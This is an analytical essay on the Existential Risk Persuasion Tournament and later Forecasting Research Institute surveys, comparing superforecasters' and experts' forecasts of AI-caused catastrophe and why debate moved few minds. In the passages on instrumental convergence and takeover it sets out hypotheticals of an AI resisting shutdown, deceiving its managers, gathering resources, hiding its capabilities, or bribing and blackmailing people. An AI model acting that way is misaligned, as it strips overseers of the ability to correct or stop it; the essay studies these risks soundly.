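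Skeptics differed widely on how much more likely mass death was than existential catastrophe. Dean gave 2.1% for the deaths of 60% of humanity and 1.5% for existential catastrophe. Blake gave 1.5% and about 0.1% for the same outcomes. Blake thought people might use AI to kill many of their enemies in a war, but would rarely want to kill everyone. Hank thought a failed genetic modification of a crop such as rice could cause mass death without any hostile AI.

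### AI may have no reason to kill

The skeptics thought that AI could have a vast range of goals and that few of these goals would require human extinction. Gus put the chance that a sentient AI would seek extinction at 15%, and expected some other skeptics to find this high. His forecast for existential catastrophe was 0.5%, so he must have thought the other conditions had about a one-in-thirty chance of all being met. Blake observed that people kill cockroaches in their homes but don't try to kill every cockroach on Earth.

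The comparison with other species helps the skeptics less than it seems to. Ike acknowledged that humans have driven many species extinct without intending to. An AI indifferent to people could do the same by taking the land, energy or materials they need. The concerned group also argued that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown. The skeptics accepted that this was possible, but thought theory alone could not show that it was likely.

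Some skeptics expected AI to learn human values because developers train it on human writing and for human purposes. Stella, a concerned participant, replied that a person can learn to predict an animal's behaviour without thinking like the animal. An AI might likewise imitate people closely in familiar situations but behave quite differently in new ones. Good behaviour in ordinary use is therefore some evidence of good motives, but not strong evidence about what an AI would do with much more power.

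### Societies respond to early harm

Many low forecasts assumed that people would notice dangerous AI and act before it could kill billions. XPT teams expected governments to regulate it and militaries to keep it away from nuclear launch decisions. The skeptics in 2023 expected companies, independent hackers and hostile states to severely test any important system. James compared human defences to an immune system, with some AIs searching for others that had gone wrong.

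Stella, though in the concerned group, offered one of the better arguments for this view. Most stories of AI takeover involve one system far ahead of every rival. But if progress is gradual, many systems of similar ability may exist at once, and those that benefit from the existing order would have reason to defend it. A superintelligent AI might then be unable to break into military computers that other very capable AIs protect.

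The concerned group doubted that protection would arrive in time. Riley noted that regulation usually comes years after the first problems, and that countries have acquired nuclear weapons despite international efforts to stop them. Companies also have an incentive to take risks, because they keep the profits of a successful system while everyone shares the danger. Some XPT participants thought militaries would give AI more control over nuclear decisions to react faster.

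Events during the 2023 project gave the skeptics some support. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited this reaction as a reason. One went from 60% to 30%. Still, it is much easier to make public statements and propose regulation than to make rules that stop a company from releasing a profitable system.

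A society also has to see harm before it can respond to it. Early accidents may lead to better safeguards if AI becomes dangerous gradually. But if a system becomes far more capable within weeks, or hides what it can do, the first serious accident may come too late for society to respond.

One participant added that his low forecast depended partly on other people's high ones, because their warnings made precautions more likely. Such a forecast already includes the benefit of safety work and would be higher without it, so it doesn't show that safety work is unnecessary.

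### Technology takes time to spread

The skeptics also thought the concerned group underestimated how long a technology takes to spread everywhere after it is invented. Companies have to build factories, persuade customers and fix faults. Ash, who said they knew from experience how hard it is to keep machines running, doubted that AI could cause extinction without enormous advances in robotics. Flint thought AI would first need a large physical presence in people's lives.

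Kim applied similar reasoning to the fear that AI would rapidly improve itself. Books helped people write more books, and computer chips helped engineers design better chips, yet neither process ran out of control. The leading AI companies employed only a few hundred researchers even though the world has millions of very clever people, so a shortage of talent was not limiting their progress. AI researchers that cost about as much as human ones might therefore change little.

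Xander replied for the concerned group that AI researchers would probably cost far less. At the time, GPT-4 cost its users about six cents for 600 or 700 words. At such prices, a company would hire many more excellent researchers, who could make their successors cheaper and better. Kim had already conceded that lower costs would change the argument. Dean pointed out that companies would still have to build data centres, which takes a lot of time and resources. That might slow the process considerably, but it is a narrower obstacle than Kim's original one.

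Quentin, also in the concerned group, called the delay in bringing AI into the economy the skeptics' most interesting and helpful point. But he did not think AI would need robots, since it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it. Vincent argued that slow adoption might even give false comfort, because economic growth could remain gradual while the most advanced systems in laboratories were already close to being dangerous.

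A survey after the XPT helps to separate the delay in developing AI from the rest of the case. FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound change. Hadshar gives the median forecasts of AI extinction:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
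| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Assuming AGI by 2070 more than quadruples the superforecasters' estimate, so doubts about its arrival were an important reason for their low forecasts. But even with that assumption, their estimate was still a sixth of the experts'. The superforecasters also seem to have expected even very capable AI to take a long time to become deadly. Going by these medians, two-thirds of their risk by 2200 comes after 2100, at least thirty years after AGI arrives, compared with a seventh of the experts' risk.

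The table is limited because only 23 experts answered the questions about AGI, and because FRI did not define extinction as precisely as it did in the tournament.

### Theories of disaster have a poor record

Blake listed earlier warnings that had sounded reasonable to many people but proved wrong: that overpopulation would cause mass famine, that Halley's Comet would poison the Earth, and that the "Y2K" date problem would bring down computer systems in 2000. Blake thought such theories failed because the world has more interacting parts than anyone can track. A long argument about AI can go wrong at many points, and nobody can yet test most of them by experiment or mathematical proof. When FRI asked for the skeptics' best arguments, Stella included the point that long, untested arguments built on vague terms such as "intelligence" are often wrong.

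This is a good reason to distrust a confident prediction of doom, but the list of failures is less informative than it looks. No such list could include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would survive to write it. Programmers also spent years repairing computer systems before 2000, so the quiet outcome does not show that the warning was baseless. Blake also included warnings of nuclear war, but admitted that it was too early to count them as mistaken.

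Some XPT teams noted that past predictions of imminent AGI had been wrong. But by 2025, AI had progressed faster on several measures than the superforecasters had predicted.

In a recorded call, Wesley, a concerned participant, asked Blake, "Why does the complexity save you?" A world too complicated to predict could produce unexpected disasters as well as unexpected escapes. Part of Blake's answer was that extinction by 2100 would have to happen within about one human lifetime, a tiny fraction of the history of the species. Blake also suspected that people overrate the importance of the period they live in.

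A rough calculation shows the appeal of this view. Humans have existed for around 300,000 years, or about 3,900 periods of 77 years. One extinction in 3,900 periods would be a rate of 0.026%, and the skeptics' median of 0.12% is more than four times as high.

But none of those earlier periods contained AI that could outthink people, so the long record is a poor guide to this danger. The skeptics themselves gave a 90% chance that very powerful AI would arrive by 2100, so the period they were forecasting isn't a typical one. Slow change in the past is some reason to doubt sudden extinction, but it can't by itself justify an estimate as low as one in a thousand.

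### Low did not mean negligible

Several skeptics objected to the idea that they were unconcerned. Gus wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and Blake considered the group's name misleading. Karger said in the podcast episode by Rodriguez and Harris that the skeptics also worried about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, to which they gave a median probability of 30%.

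A 1% chance that AI kills at least 60% of a population of eight billion implies at least 48 million expected deaths. The concerned group's 32% implies more than 1.5 billion. Blake argued that governments should respond the same way to a 1% and a 25% chance of such a disaster, because both are far too high. That argument is reasonable for precautions with few downsides. It is less convincing for measures such as stopping AI development for decades, because a government would have to weigh the lives a halt might save against the medical and economic benefits it would delay.

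The superforecasters' choices about how to allocate resources also show that they took AI seriously. Before and after the XPT, FRI asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000, 100 new researchers and a hypothetical $50 billion. AI received the largest share in 11 of the 12 sets of answers. The exception was the superforecasters' division of the $50 billion after the tournament, when they gave the most to nuclear weapons.

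Hadshar reports that AI's percentage share was smallest on the $50 billion question for both groups in both surveys. The questions did not cover whether this money should come from hospitals or schools. The answers show that superforecasters gave AI high priority among threats to humanity, but not how much they thought society should spend on it overall.

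## The case for high estimates, and whether the experts were typical

Participants who gave high forecasts agreed with the skeptics that AI would probably outperform people at most kinds of thinking by 2100, but disagreed about what would follow. They thought such AI would be dangerous unless people first solved some hard problems, and they doubted that people would do so in time.

### Precautions have to keep working

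The skeptics argued that catastrophe would require a long chain of steps, and the concerned group replied that survival also requires many things to go right. According to Hadshar's summary, XPT teams also argued that an AI might need to succeed only once, while human precautions have to work every time.

A yearly risk that few people would worry about can become substantial over decades. The AI experts' forecast of a 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100 is equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.16% a year, or one in 600, over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100.

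The number of developers matters too. Suppose 20 companies and governments each build an AI capable of mass killing, and each has a 99% chance of keeping it under control. The chance that all 20 succeed is 82%. If each has a 95% chance, the chance that all 20 succeed falls to 36%.

A skeptic can fairly object that losing control of one AI is not necessarily a catastrophe, since the 19 others might still work for their owners and help contain it. The calculation also treats the 20 outcomes as independent, although developers would probably become more careful after a rival's accident. If all the developers relied on the same safety method, the chance of at least one failure could be as low as 1%, but all 20 systems might then fail together, leaving none to help contain them.

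### What happened to other species

The concerned group also pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals on most continents after humans came. The moa, a giant flightless bird, lived in New Zealand for millions of years but died out within about two centuries of people's arrival.

If this is the right comparison, humanity's long survival is weak evidence that it will keep surviving. Moa had survived for far longer than humans have, and a forecaster who relied on that record when people first settled New Zealand would have been badly wrong about the next two hundred years. The example would also weaken the case of the skeptics, who tended to think sudden extinction unlikely because they assumed that the world changes slowly.

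The comparison with species that people drove to extinction has weaknesses. Rats, pigeons and many insects thrive among people, and the animals that died out were often large and slow to breed. More importantly, people build AI, choose how to train it and can test it before they use it, whereas the moa had no control over what its hunters were like. The fate of other species is therefore a good illustration of what could happen if people lose control of AI, but it does not show that they will lose control.

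The two groups also disagreed about when the comparison would start to apply. Rosenberg and colleagues asked in what year AI would become the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. A skeptic could therefore accept the concerned group's comparison with the moa and still give a very low forecast for 2100.

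### A technology without precedent

Good forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. To estimate the chance that a government will fall this year, they look at how often similar governments have fallen. Nobody can do this for AI that outthinks people, because no such AI has ever existed.

New technologies have surprised clever people. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the prospect of useful atomic energy in 1933, twelve years before the first atomic bombs. But many predicted revolutions turned out smaller than their supporters hoped. Peter McCluskey (2023), in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, recalls that XPT skeptics cited the internet, which had done less for economic growth than people expected. McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster but was more worried about AI than most other superforecasters, thought many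 skeptics saw recent progress as one more round of hype in a field that had disappointed people for decades.

The lack of a precedent removes one argument for a very low estimate without supplying an argument for a high one. It does, however, make extreme confidence hard to defend. Suppose a forecaster thinks the skeptics are probably right, but gives a 10% chance that the concerned group understands the problem better. She could combine their final forecasts of existential catastrophe like this:

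90% × 0.12% + 10% × 20% = 2.1%

Her estimate is about 17 times the skeptics' median, although she mostly agrees with them. For her estimate to stay below 0.2%, she would have to give the concerned group's view less than about a 1 in 250 chance of being right.

An obvious objection is that the same calculation would make her afraid of every alarming theory. If she gave a 10% weight to each new prediction of the end of the world, her estimate of the total risk would be implausibly high. She therefore has to judge how good a theory is before deciding how much weight to give it, and the two groups disagreed about how good this one was. Even so, one in 250 is a very small weight for a view that many well-informed people hold after careful thought.

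### Why an AI might resist control

The theory that mattered most to this dispute, instrumental convergence, holds that intelligent agents with very different final goals would develop similar intermediate ones, because some things help with almost any goal. Rosenberg and colleagues list acquiring resources, avoiding destruction and avoiding interference from others as intermediate goals.

An AI could have reasons to seek power and resist control without hating anyone. If a company told a very capable AI to make its shipping business as profitable as possible, the AI would have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it couldn't increase profits afterward. It would have a reason to acquire money and computers, because they would help it do the job. It would also have a reason to deceive the managers or reduce their power, because they might change its instructions.

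XPT teams described several ways AI could kill people. An AI might act against humans before they could shut it down, or pursue its goal so relentlessly that it used up resources people need to live. Several AIs might also fight each other for resources and kill humans as a side effect. The last possibility weakens the hope that rival AIs would keep each other in check.

This argument applies equally to an indifferent machine, so the skeptics' point that AI may have no wish to kill does not rebut it. Some XPT participants suggested that AI might look for resources in space rather than on Earth. But it would first need a lot of energy and material from Earth to get there, and it might take what it needed.

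A stronger objection is that the argument assumes an AI that pursues its goal without limit. A taxi driver wants to get her passenger to the airport but doesn't try to seize the road network to save five minutes. If developers can build AI that limits its efforts in this way, it would lack most of the reasons to seek power.

Such disputes are hard to settle by reasoning alone. The skeptics said demonstrations of dangerous behaviour in real systems would change their minds more than theory would. The concerned group would worry less if AI kept improving for years without showing such behaviour.

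### Unsolved problems and the pressure to hurry

Alignment means making an AI reliably do what people want, and the concerned participants thought nobody yet knew how to do it for systems more capable than humans. XPT teams with high forecasts argued that safety research was advancing more slowly than AI. They also thought the research was underfunded, partly because the risk sounds strange and partly because everybody benefits from safety work whether or not they pay for it.

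They also feared that developers might have few chances to learn from their mistakes. Engineers made aircraft safe by studying crashes and correcting their causes, which worked because even a crash that killed hundreds of people left the engineers free to try again. If an AI improved very quickly and then escaped human control, developers might not get a second attempt.

Teams that gave low forecasts pointed out that AI safety was a growing field and that AI could itself help with the research. The second point is promising, but researchers would need a way to know that the AI's help was honest. They might use weaker systems they already trust to check stronger ones, or rely on the fact that checking a solution is often easier than finding it. Both approaches work best if AI improves gradually, so the disagreement about alignment depends partly on the disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

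Competition could make all of this harder. Suppose two companies would both prefer to spend an extra year testing their systems. If only one waits, it loses its customers to the other, so both release early. XPT teams expected similar pressure to lead organisations to put AI in charge of critical systems because it was more efficient, even if they doubted its safety. Participants with low forecasts expected caution and regulation to prevent this.

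More recent evidence partly supports both sides. The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a group of experts and superforecasters called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the panel's ninth survey, in which the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

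Some panellists expected an early restriction because the AI company Anthropic had already chosen to withhold a model called Mythos. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's later models. These events support the skeptics' belief that companies and governments respond to danger. But the government acted only after the models' release, and a 50% chance of a restriction by 2030 leaves a 50% chance that none of the three will have stopped a release by then.

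### Who the experts were

The XPT's AI experts found the case for high estimates more convincing than the superforecasters did. This difference is more informative if the experts were typical of AI experts in general than if FRI mainly attracted people who were already convinced.

FRI selected 80 experts: 32 on AI, 15 on long-term risks in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate. To find them, it contacted university departments, research labs and organisations working on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest, and FRI offered places to those it considered most expert.

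Many of the experts had connections to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and in which many people consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. About 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the working paper that a reader quotes beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. In the previous year, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk.

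Who volunteers for a tournament can greatly affect its median forecast. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 AI researchers, 800 put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and 200 put it at 20%. If one in a hundred of the first group and one in ten of the second volunteer, the tournament will have 8 people who say 1% and 20 who say 20%. Its median will be 20%, although the median for the whole field is 1%.

The real effect is much harder to estimate. The 42% covers experts in every subject, so the share among the 32 AI experts may have been higher or lower. The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. Some people may worry about AI because their friends in the movement do, while others may have become worried by studying the problem and then looked for people who shared their concern. In either case, attending a meetup doesn't show that their arguments are wrong.

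The forecasts on nuclear war also count against the idea that the experts simply repeated the opinions of the effective altruism movement. The nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%. That is more than five times the figure given by Toby Ord, one of the movement's best-known thinkers, even though his definition of disaster is broader. One commenter on FRI's announcement found this especially surprising in a sample with so many links to the movement.

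*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it. People would make this mistake if most of the colleagues they talked to shared their worries, but they might also make it if they overestimated how persuasive their arguments were. The finding is therefore consistent with an unusual sample but doesn't prove the sample was unusual.

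FRI warned that the people who signed up could not be considered representative of experts in their fields. The concerned group in the 2023 project was even less representative, because its members were referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the wider effective altruism community. Their 20% estimate is useful for understanding the case for high risk, but quoting it as what AI experts believe would be misleading.

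### Who dropped out

Experts dropped out of the tournament at a higher rate than superforecasters, 51% compared with 19% according to a reader's comment on FRI's announcement. The commenter suggests that months of forecasting was a familiar hobby for superforecasters but an odd use of time for most academics. The experts who joined and stayed may therefore have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity.

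This explanation is plausible, and it fits at least one departure. One participant who withdrew had doubted existential risk from the start, and recalled that it was tedious to reword the same doubt for each new question. But that participant was not an academic, and one person's memory is not enough to establish why dozens of experts left.

FRI's final sample contained 32 AI experts, and nearly all of them answered the AI questions, so the 51% also does not mean that half the AI experts are missing from the headline figures. The AI experts may have stayed longer than the other specialists, FRI may have counted the last forecasts of people who later left, or the 32 may be those who remained after others had left.

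If the most worried people stayed longest, the 21 AI experts who answered FRI's later survey should have had a higher median forecast for AI extinction than the full group. Their median was lower, at 2% against 3%. This test is limited because a few answers could explain the difference, and the comparison leaves out experts who left early or never applied. Still, it doesn't support the idea that dropout raised the experts' figure, though the departures may have made the debates less useful.

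### Did the experts know enough about AI?

McCluskey worried less that the experts were unusually committed than that they knew too little. He thought he understood AI risk as well as any expert he met, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, the technique behind modern AI. He thought FRI had chosen people with respectable publications on one of the risks, who would forecast better than media pundits but perhaps not by much. He doubted that FRI had the money or prestige to attract the very best experts.

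Another participant, who was skeptical about AI risk, similarly thought that most of the worried participants had only a superficial understanding of machine learning. According to FRI's more favorable description, the experts included well-published AI researchers from leading companies and universities, as well as graduate students and think-tank researchers.

These accounts can all be true. McCluskey saw only a small fraction of the participants, and 32 AI experts spread across mixed teams would have meant only a few on each. He may also have failed to recognise some of the experts. One participant remembered a team of about a dozen "mostly anonymous usernames", which would have made it hard to tell a leading researcher from a student.

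Better-informed experts might have given either higher or lower forecasts. McCluskey thought people who followed the research closely could see how quickly AI was improving. He gave more weight to how the views of leading researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio changed after the tournament than to anything in the XPT. The skeptical participant, however, thought deeper knowledge of machine learning would make people less afraid.

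Knowledge of machine learning also covers only part of the question. It helps forecasters judge what AI systems will be able to do and how reliably people can control them. Whether a dangerous system could start a war, spread a disease or survive a determined attempt to shut it down also depends on what soldiers, doctors and governments do. Someone who designs excellent AI systems may know no more about war, disease or government than a well-read superforecaster.

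### What other groups have forecast

Other samples can give a better idea of whether the XPT's experts were typical, and Hadshar lists several earlier estimates for 2100. In a survey by the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, the estimate was 5% for superintelligent AI killing a billion people and also 5% for extinction. Metaculus users gave 3.99% for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity and 1.9% for extinction. The XPT experts' 3% for extinction lies between the two earlier extinction estimates, but their 12% for catastrophe is well above both earlier estimates for mass deaths. These surveys probably also attracted people with a special interest in such risks, so they are not a very independent check.

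LEAP offers a closer comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute set it up as a three-year panel to track what experts, superforecasters and the public expect from AI (*Introducing LEAP*). Its surveys have covered robotics, the economy and scientific research as well as disasters, so it should appeal to a wider range of people than a tournament about existential risk. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts in August and September 2025: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

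LEAP's ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about a catastrophe very similar to the XPT's, with the same 10% threshold and five-year limit, but it specified that AI must cause the catastrophe directly. A forecaster might therefore exclude a nuclear war that AI had only helped to start, but include it under the XPT's wording. This would make the LEAP figures somewhat lower. Apart from that, it is reasonable to compare the two.

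The overall LEAP medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which also presents forecasts made by AI models:

| Chance of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress by 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
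| LEAP experts, if AI progress by 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For 2050 and 2100, the LEAP experts' overall forecasts are about two-fifths as high as those of the XPT's AI experts and more than twice as high as those of its superforecasters. On a ratio scale, they are almost exactly halfway between the two groups.

The LEAP experts' forecast for 2030, 0.3%, is close to the XPT experts' 0.35%, but it covers only about four and a half years, compared with about eight for the XPT forecast. The LEAP experts therefore gave an average yearly risk about one and a half times as high. For the decades after 2030, they gave an average yearly risk less than half as high as the XPT experts did.

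Part of the gap probably comes from the sample. The LEAP experts also gave a lower probability of catastrophe from all causes by 2100. Their figure was 10%, compared with 20% among the XPT's experts and 9% among its superforecasters. If the two groups of experts differed only in what the XPT's AI specialists knew about AI, their totals should be closer. The XPT seems to have attracted experts who worried more about disasters in general, as one would expect of a tournament that recruited people who study them.

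But the two groups also answered almost four years apart. In that time, experts may have become more worried as AI systems improved, or less worried as companies and governments began to respond. The LEAP panel also includes many economists and policy researchers, who might not have counted as AI experts in the XPT. FRI would have to ask both kinds of expert the same question at the same time to separate these explanations.

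Expectations about how fast AI will progress could also explain much of the gap. FRI asked the LEAP experts for forecasts under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Under the rapid scenario, the experts forecast 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, close to the XPT AI experts' 5% and 12%. Under the slow scenario, they forecast 2% by 2100, close to the XPT superforecasters' 2.13%.

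If these were the only two possibilities, someone who held all the LEAP medians would be giving the rapid world a weight of about 25% based on the 2050 forecasts, or about 38% based on the 2100 forecasts. These weights are only a rough guide, because many possible worlds lie between the two. They do suggest that the LEAP experts' 5% should not reassure anyone who expects AI to match the best humans by 2030, because the same experts would double their forecast if that happened.

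A single median also hides a lot of disagreement within the panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts across all questions came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The XPT could not have captured a single "expert view" of AI by recruiting a better sample, because no such view exists.

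The experts and superforecasters on the panel largely agreed about smaller disasters. FRI asked how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave 35%. Both groups of forecasters most often expected such harm to come from cyberattacks or from AI errors in critical infrastructure. In their written explanations, panellists disagreed about whether events like these would lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

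## Why four months of discussion changed few minds

The superforecasters and AI experts in the XPT had months to read each other's arguments, and FRI paid them for arguing well, but they finished far apart on AI. Supporters of forecasting contests had reason to hope for more agreement because, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), such contests could "open closed minds" in polarized scientific and policy debates.

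### How far the forecasts moved

In the podcast episode by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger gave the medians for AI extinction by 2100 from the first stage, when participants worked alone. They can be compared with the final ones:

| | First stage | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Difference | 5.5 points | 2.6 points |
| Ratio | 12 | 7.9 |

All of the narrowing came from the experts, who halved their forecast. The superforecasters moved further from the experts' original view. If the superforecasters had stayed at 0.5%, the experts' final forecast would have been six times theirs. McCluskey noticed the same pattern in FRI's results, and wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that existential risk specialists as a whole showed no clear trend.

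Karger was reluctant to credit persuasion for the halving of the experts' forecast. He thought news about AI safety during those months might have reassured them. The median could also have fallen because some experts dropped out. Suppose five experts begin at 1%, 3%, 6%, 9% and 20%, and the two most worried leave. The median falls from 6% to 3% although nobody has changed their mind. Karger called the uneven dropout a big problem for measuring changes in belief, though he thought the people who left would not have changed their forecasts much if they had stayed.

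The drop in the experts' forecasts is also less certain than it looks. Karger said that it passes the usual test of statistical significance if the forecasts are independent, but teammates read the same comments. If one comment persuades six people on a team to lower their forecasts, a test that counts six separate changes of mind will exaggerate the evidence.

Outside reviewers raised similar problems. The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published two reviews of FRI's working paper, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2*. It later had the AI model Claude compare the reviewers' criticisms with the version of the paper that appeared in a journal in 2025. The resulting *Deep Analysis* has not been verified, so it is only a provisional guide to the reviews. It lists complaints that FRI had not measured how far the forecasts depended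 on each other, had done no statistical inference, had combined the forecasts in unsuitable ways, and had given confidence intervals that did not properly capture the uncertainty. The reviewers also asked whether FRI had accounted enough for bias from people dropping out. According to the comparison, the journal article uses the same statistical methods as the working paper and discusses dropout less. The article does report that 72 superforecasters and 39 experts completed all four stages.

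Individual behaviour is better evidence that persuasion mostly failed. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. The prizes for good arguments may have been a weak motive. FRI paid the participants whose comments and explanations were voted most useful by their teammates, but McCluskey wrote that he gave these rewards little attention.

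An expert who commented on McCluskey's account thought he had convinced quite a few participants to raise their forecasts by mentioning considerations they had missed and clearing up misreadings of the questions. He accepted that the overall change was small. Both can be true, because a group's median stays the same if as many members cross it going up as going down.

Even when forecasters converge, their forecasts do not always improve. McCluskey reports that participants converged more than usual on the cost of the largest AI training run, and that the AI experts cut their forecast from $10 billion to $180 million. His own forecast was $300 million for 2024 and $12 billion for 2030. When he wrote in 2023, he had already seen an estimate of up to $150 million for a single model, so the discussion may have moved the experts away from a better forecast. Very few experts may have been involved,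 since only two AI experts answered a similar question about computing power.

### How much evidence a change of mind requires

The size of the remaining gap is easier to judge in odds. A probability of 0.38% is odds of about 1 to 262, and 3% is about 1 to 32. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, multiplies the old odds by the strength of the new evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if extinction is coming ÷ chance of seeing it if not)

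To move from 0.38% to 3%, a superforecaster would need evidence that is about eight times as likely if extinction is coming as if it is not.

If AI has a 0.38% chance of causing extinction, it does so in 380 of 100,000 possible futures. Suppose researchers then discover something about AI that they would find in 80% of those futures but only 10% of the other 99,620. That leaves 304 futures with extinction and 9,962 without, so the chance of extinction rises to about 3%.

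This is a fairly ordinary amount of evidence. A positive result from a medical test that detects 80% of sick people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones is equally strong. Three independent findings, each twice as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't, would also be enough. An expert would need equally strong evidence in the other direction to move from 3% to 0.38%. The experts' median fell from 6% to 3%, as it would after evidence about twice as likely in a world without AI extinction as in a world with it.

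But participants mostly exchanged arguments, and it is hard to say how much more likely an argument is to exist if its conclusion is true than if it is false. An argument that a superforecaster had already considered gave her no reason to change her forecast. If four experts repeated a point they had all taken from the same book, she had little more evidence than if only one had made it.

### Why honest people might be expected to agree

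Two honest people who share what they know should usually end up closer to agreement. Suppose Farah and Goran both start out believing there is a 1% chance that AI will cause human extinction. Farah then reads a study that leads her to quadruple her odds, which raises her forecast to about 4%. Goran reads a different study that leads him to halve his, which lowers his forecast to 0.5%. If they show each other the studies, each will apply both changes to the original odds, doubling them, and they will agree on about 2%.

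Farah and Goran may not even need to show each other the studies. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two rational people begin with the same assumptions, and each one's current probability is common knowledge between them, the two probabilities must be equal. Farah should take Goran's low number as a sign that he has seen something reassuring, and he should take her high number as a sign that she has seen something alarming.

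This result depends on a good deal of trust. Farah has to believe that Goran's number reflects evidence and not his temperament or his friends' opinions. Karger described an exchange that stalled when an expert relied on Toby Ord's estimate and a superforecaster asked why anyone should trust one philosopher's opinion. A superforecaster could suspect that the experts had chosen their field because they were already worried, while an expert could suspect that the superforecasters knew too little about AI. Both suspicions are reasonable, and each gives the person who holds it a reason to put less weight on the other side's numbers.

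Participants also couldn't always share what they knew. A biology expert who commented on the blog Astral Codex Ten had failed to persuade superforecasters about engineered pathogens, partly because the tournament's rules barred sharing dangerous information. AI experts could speak more freely, but some of their evidence was hard to put into words. McCluskey had the impression that the most general AI system outperformed people in under 1% of human thinking a decade earlier and in about 10% by 2022, but he could not turn this into evidence that a doubter would have to accept.

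The assumption of a common starting point may have been the least accurate. Suppose Farah had started at 5% and Goran at 0.5%, and both then accepted evidence that doubled the odds. She would end at 9.5% and he at 1%. Her forecast would still be nearly ten times his, even though they had shared all their evidence and reasoned correctly.

Karger thought people who worried about AI also tended to worry about other threats because of their general beliefs about how fragile or resilient the world is. People form such beliefs over many years from what they know of history and politics, so a few comments about AI would hardly change them. This could explain why even the most active participants changed their views so little. Different starting points probably explain only part of the gap, though, because McCluskey also described doubters who never looked closely at the evidence he thought most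 important.

### Too little time on too many questions

Many participants blamed the tournament itself. McCluskey thought FRI had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. The organisers asked each person to focus on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to discuss a few main disagreements, such as when AI would become dangerous if it did not share human goals, and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability.

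Participants had little time. Applicants had promised at least 36 to 48 hours in total, including time to read other people's arguments and write replies. That is about three hours per question for 15 questions, or less than 50 minutes each for all 59. One participant who commented on FRI's announcement had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. The biology expert agreed that fewer questions would have been better, and had copied the prevailing view on AI, which brings forecasts closer together without persuading anyone.

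Discussion also faded. One person, whom FRI apparently counted as a superforecaster but who denied being one, remembered only about a third of the group taking part. Another lost motivation because everything took longer than expected. Replies often took more than a week, and by then the participant had forgotten the question and had to rely on notes. Karger, who followed the conversations as they happened, thought some were excellent but compared others to "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand".

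Still, more time might not have helped much. McCluskey thought discussion had become far less useful after a couple of weeks, and he found almost nothing new in other teams' summaries. Few of the people who stayed active changed their minds either, which suggests that fading interest was not the main obstacle. The 2023 project, which gave 22 people about eight weeks to discuss only AI, also did little to bring the two sides closer.

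A participant who was skeptical about AI risk commented on Astral Codex Ten that the tournament's format worked well enough when people disagreed by degrees, but could not handle their fundamental disagreements about AI. This explanation fits the results better than a general shortage of time, because people who disagree about whether a theory makes sense have much more to discuss than people who accept it and only need to settle on a number.

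### Written comments and divided teams

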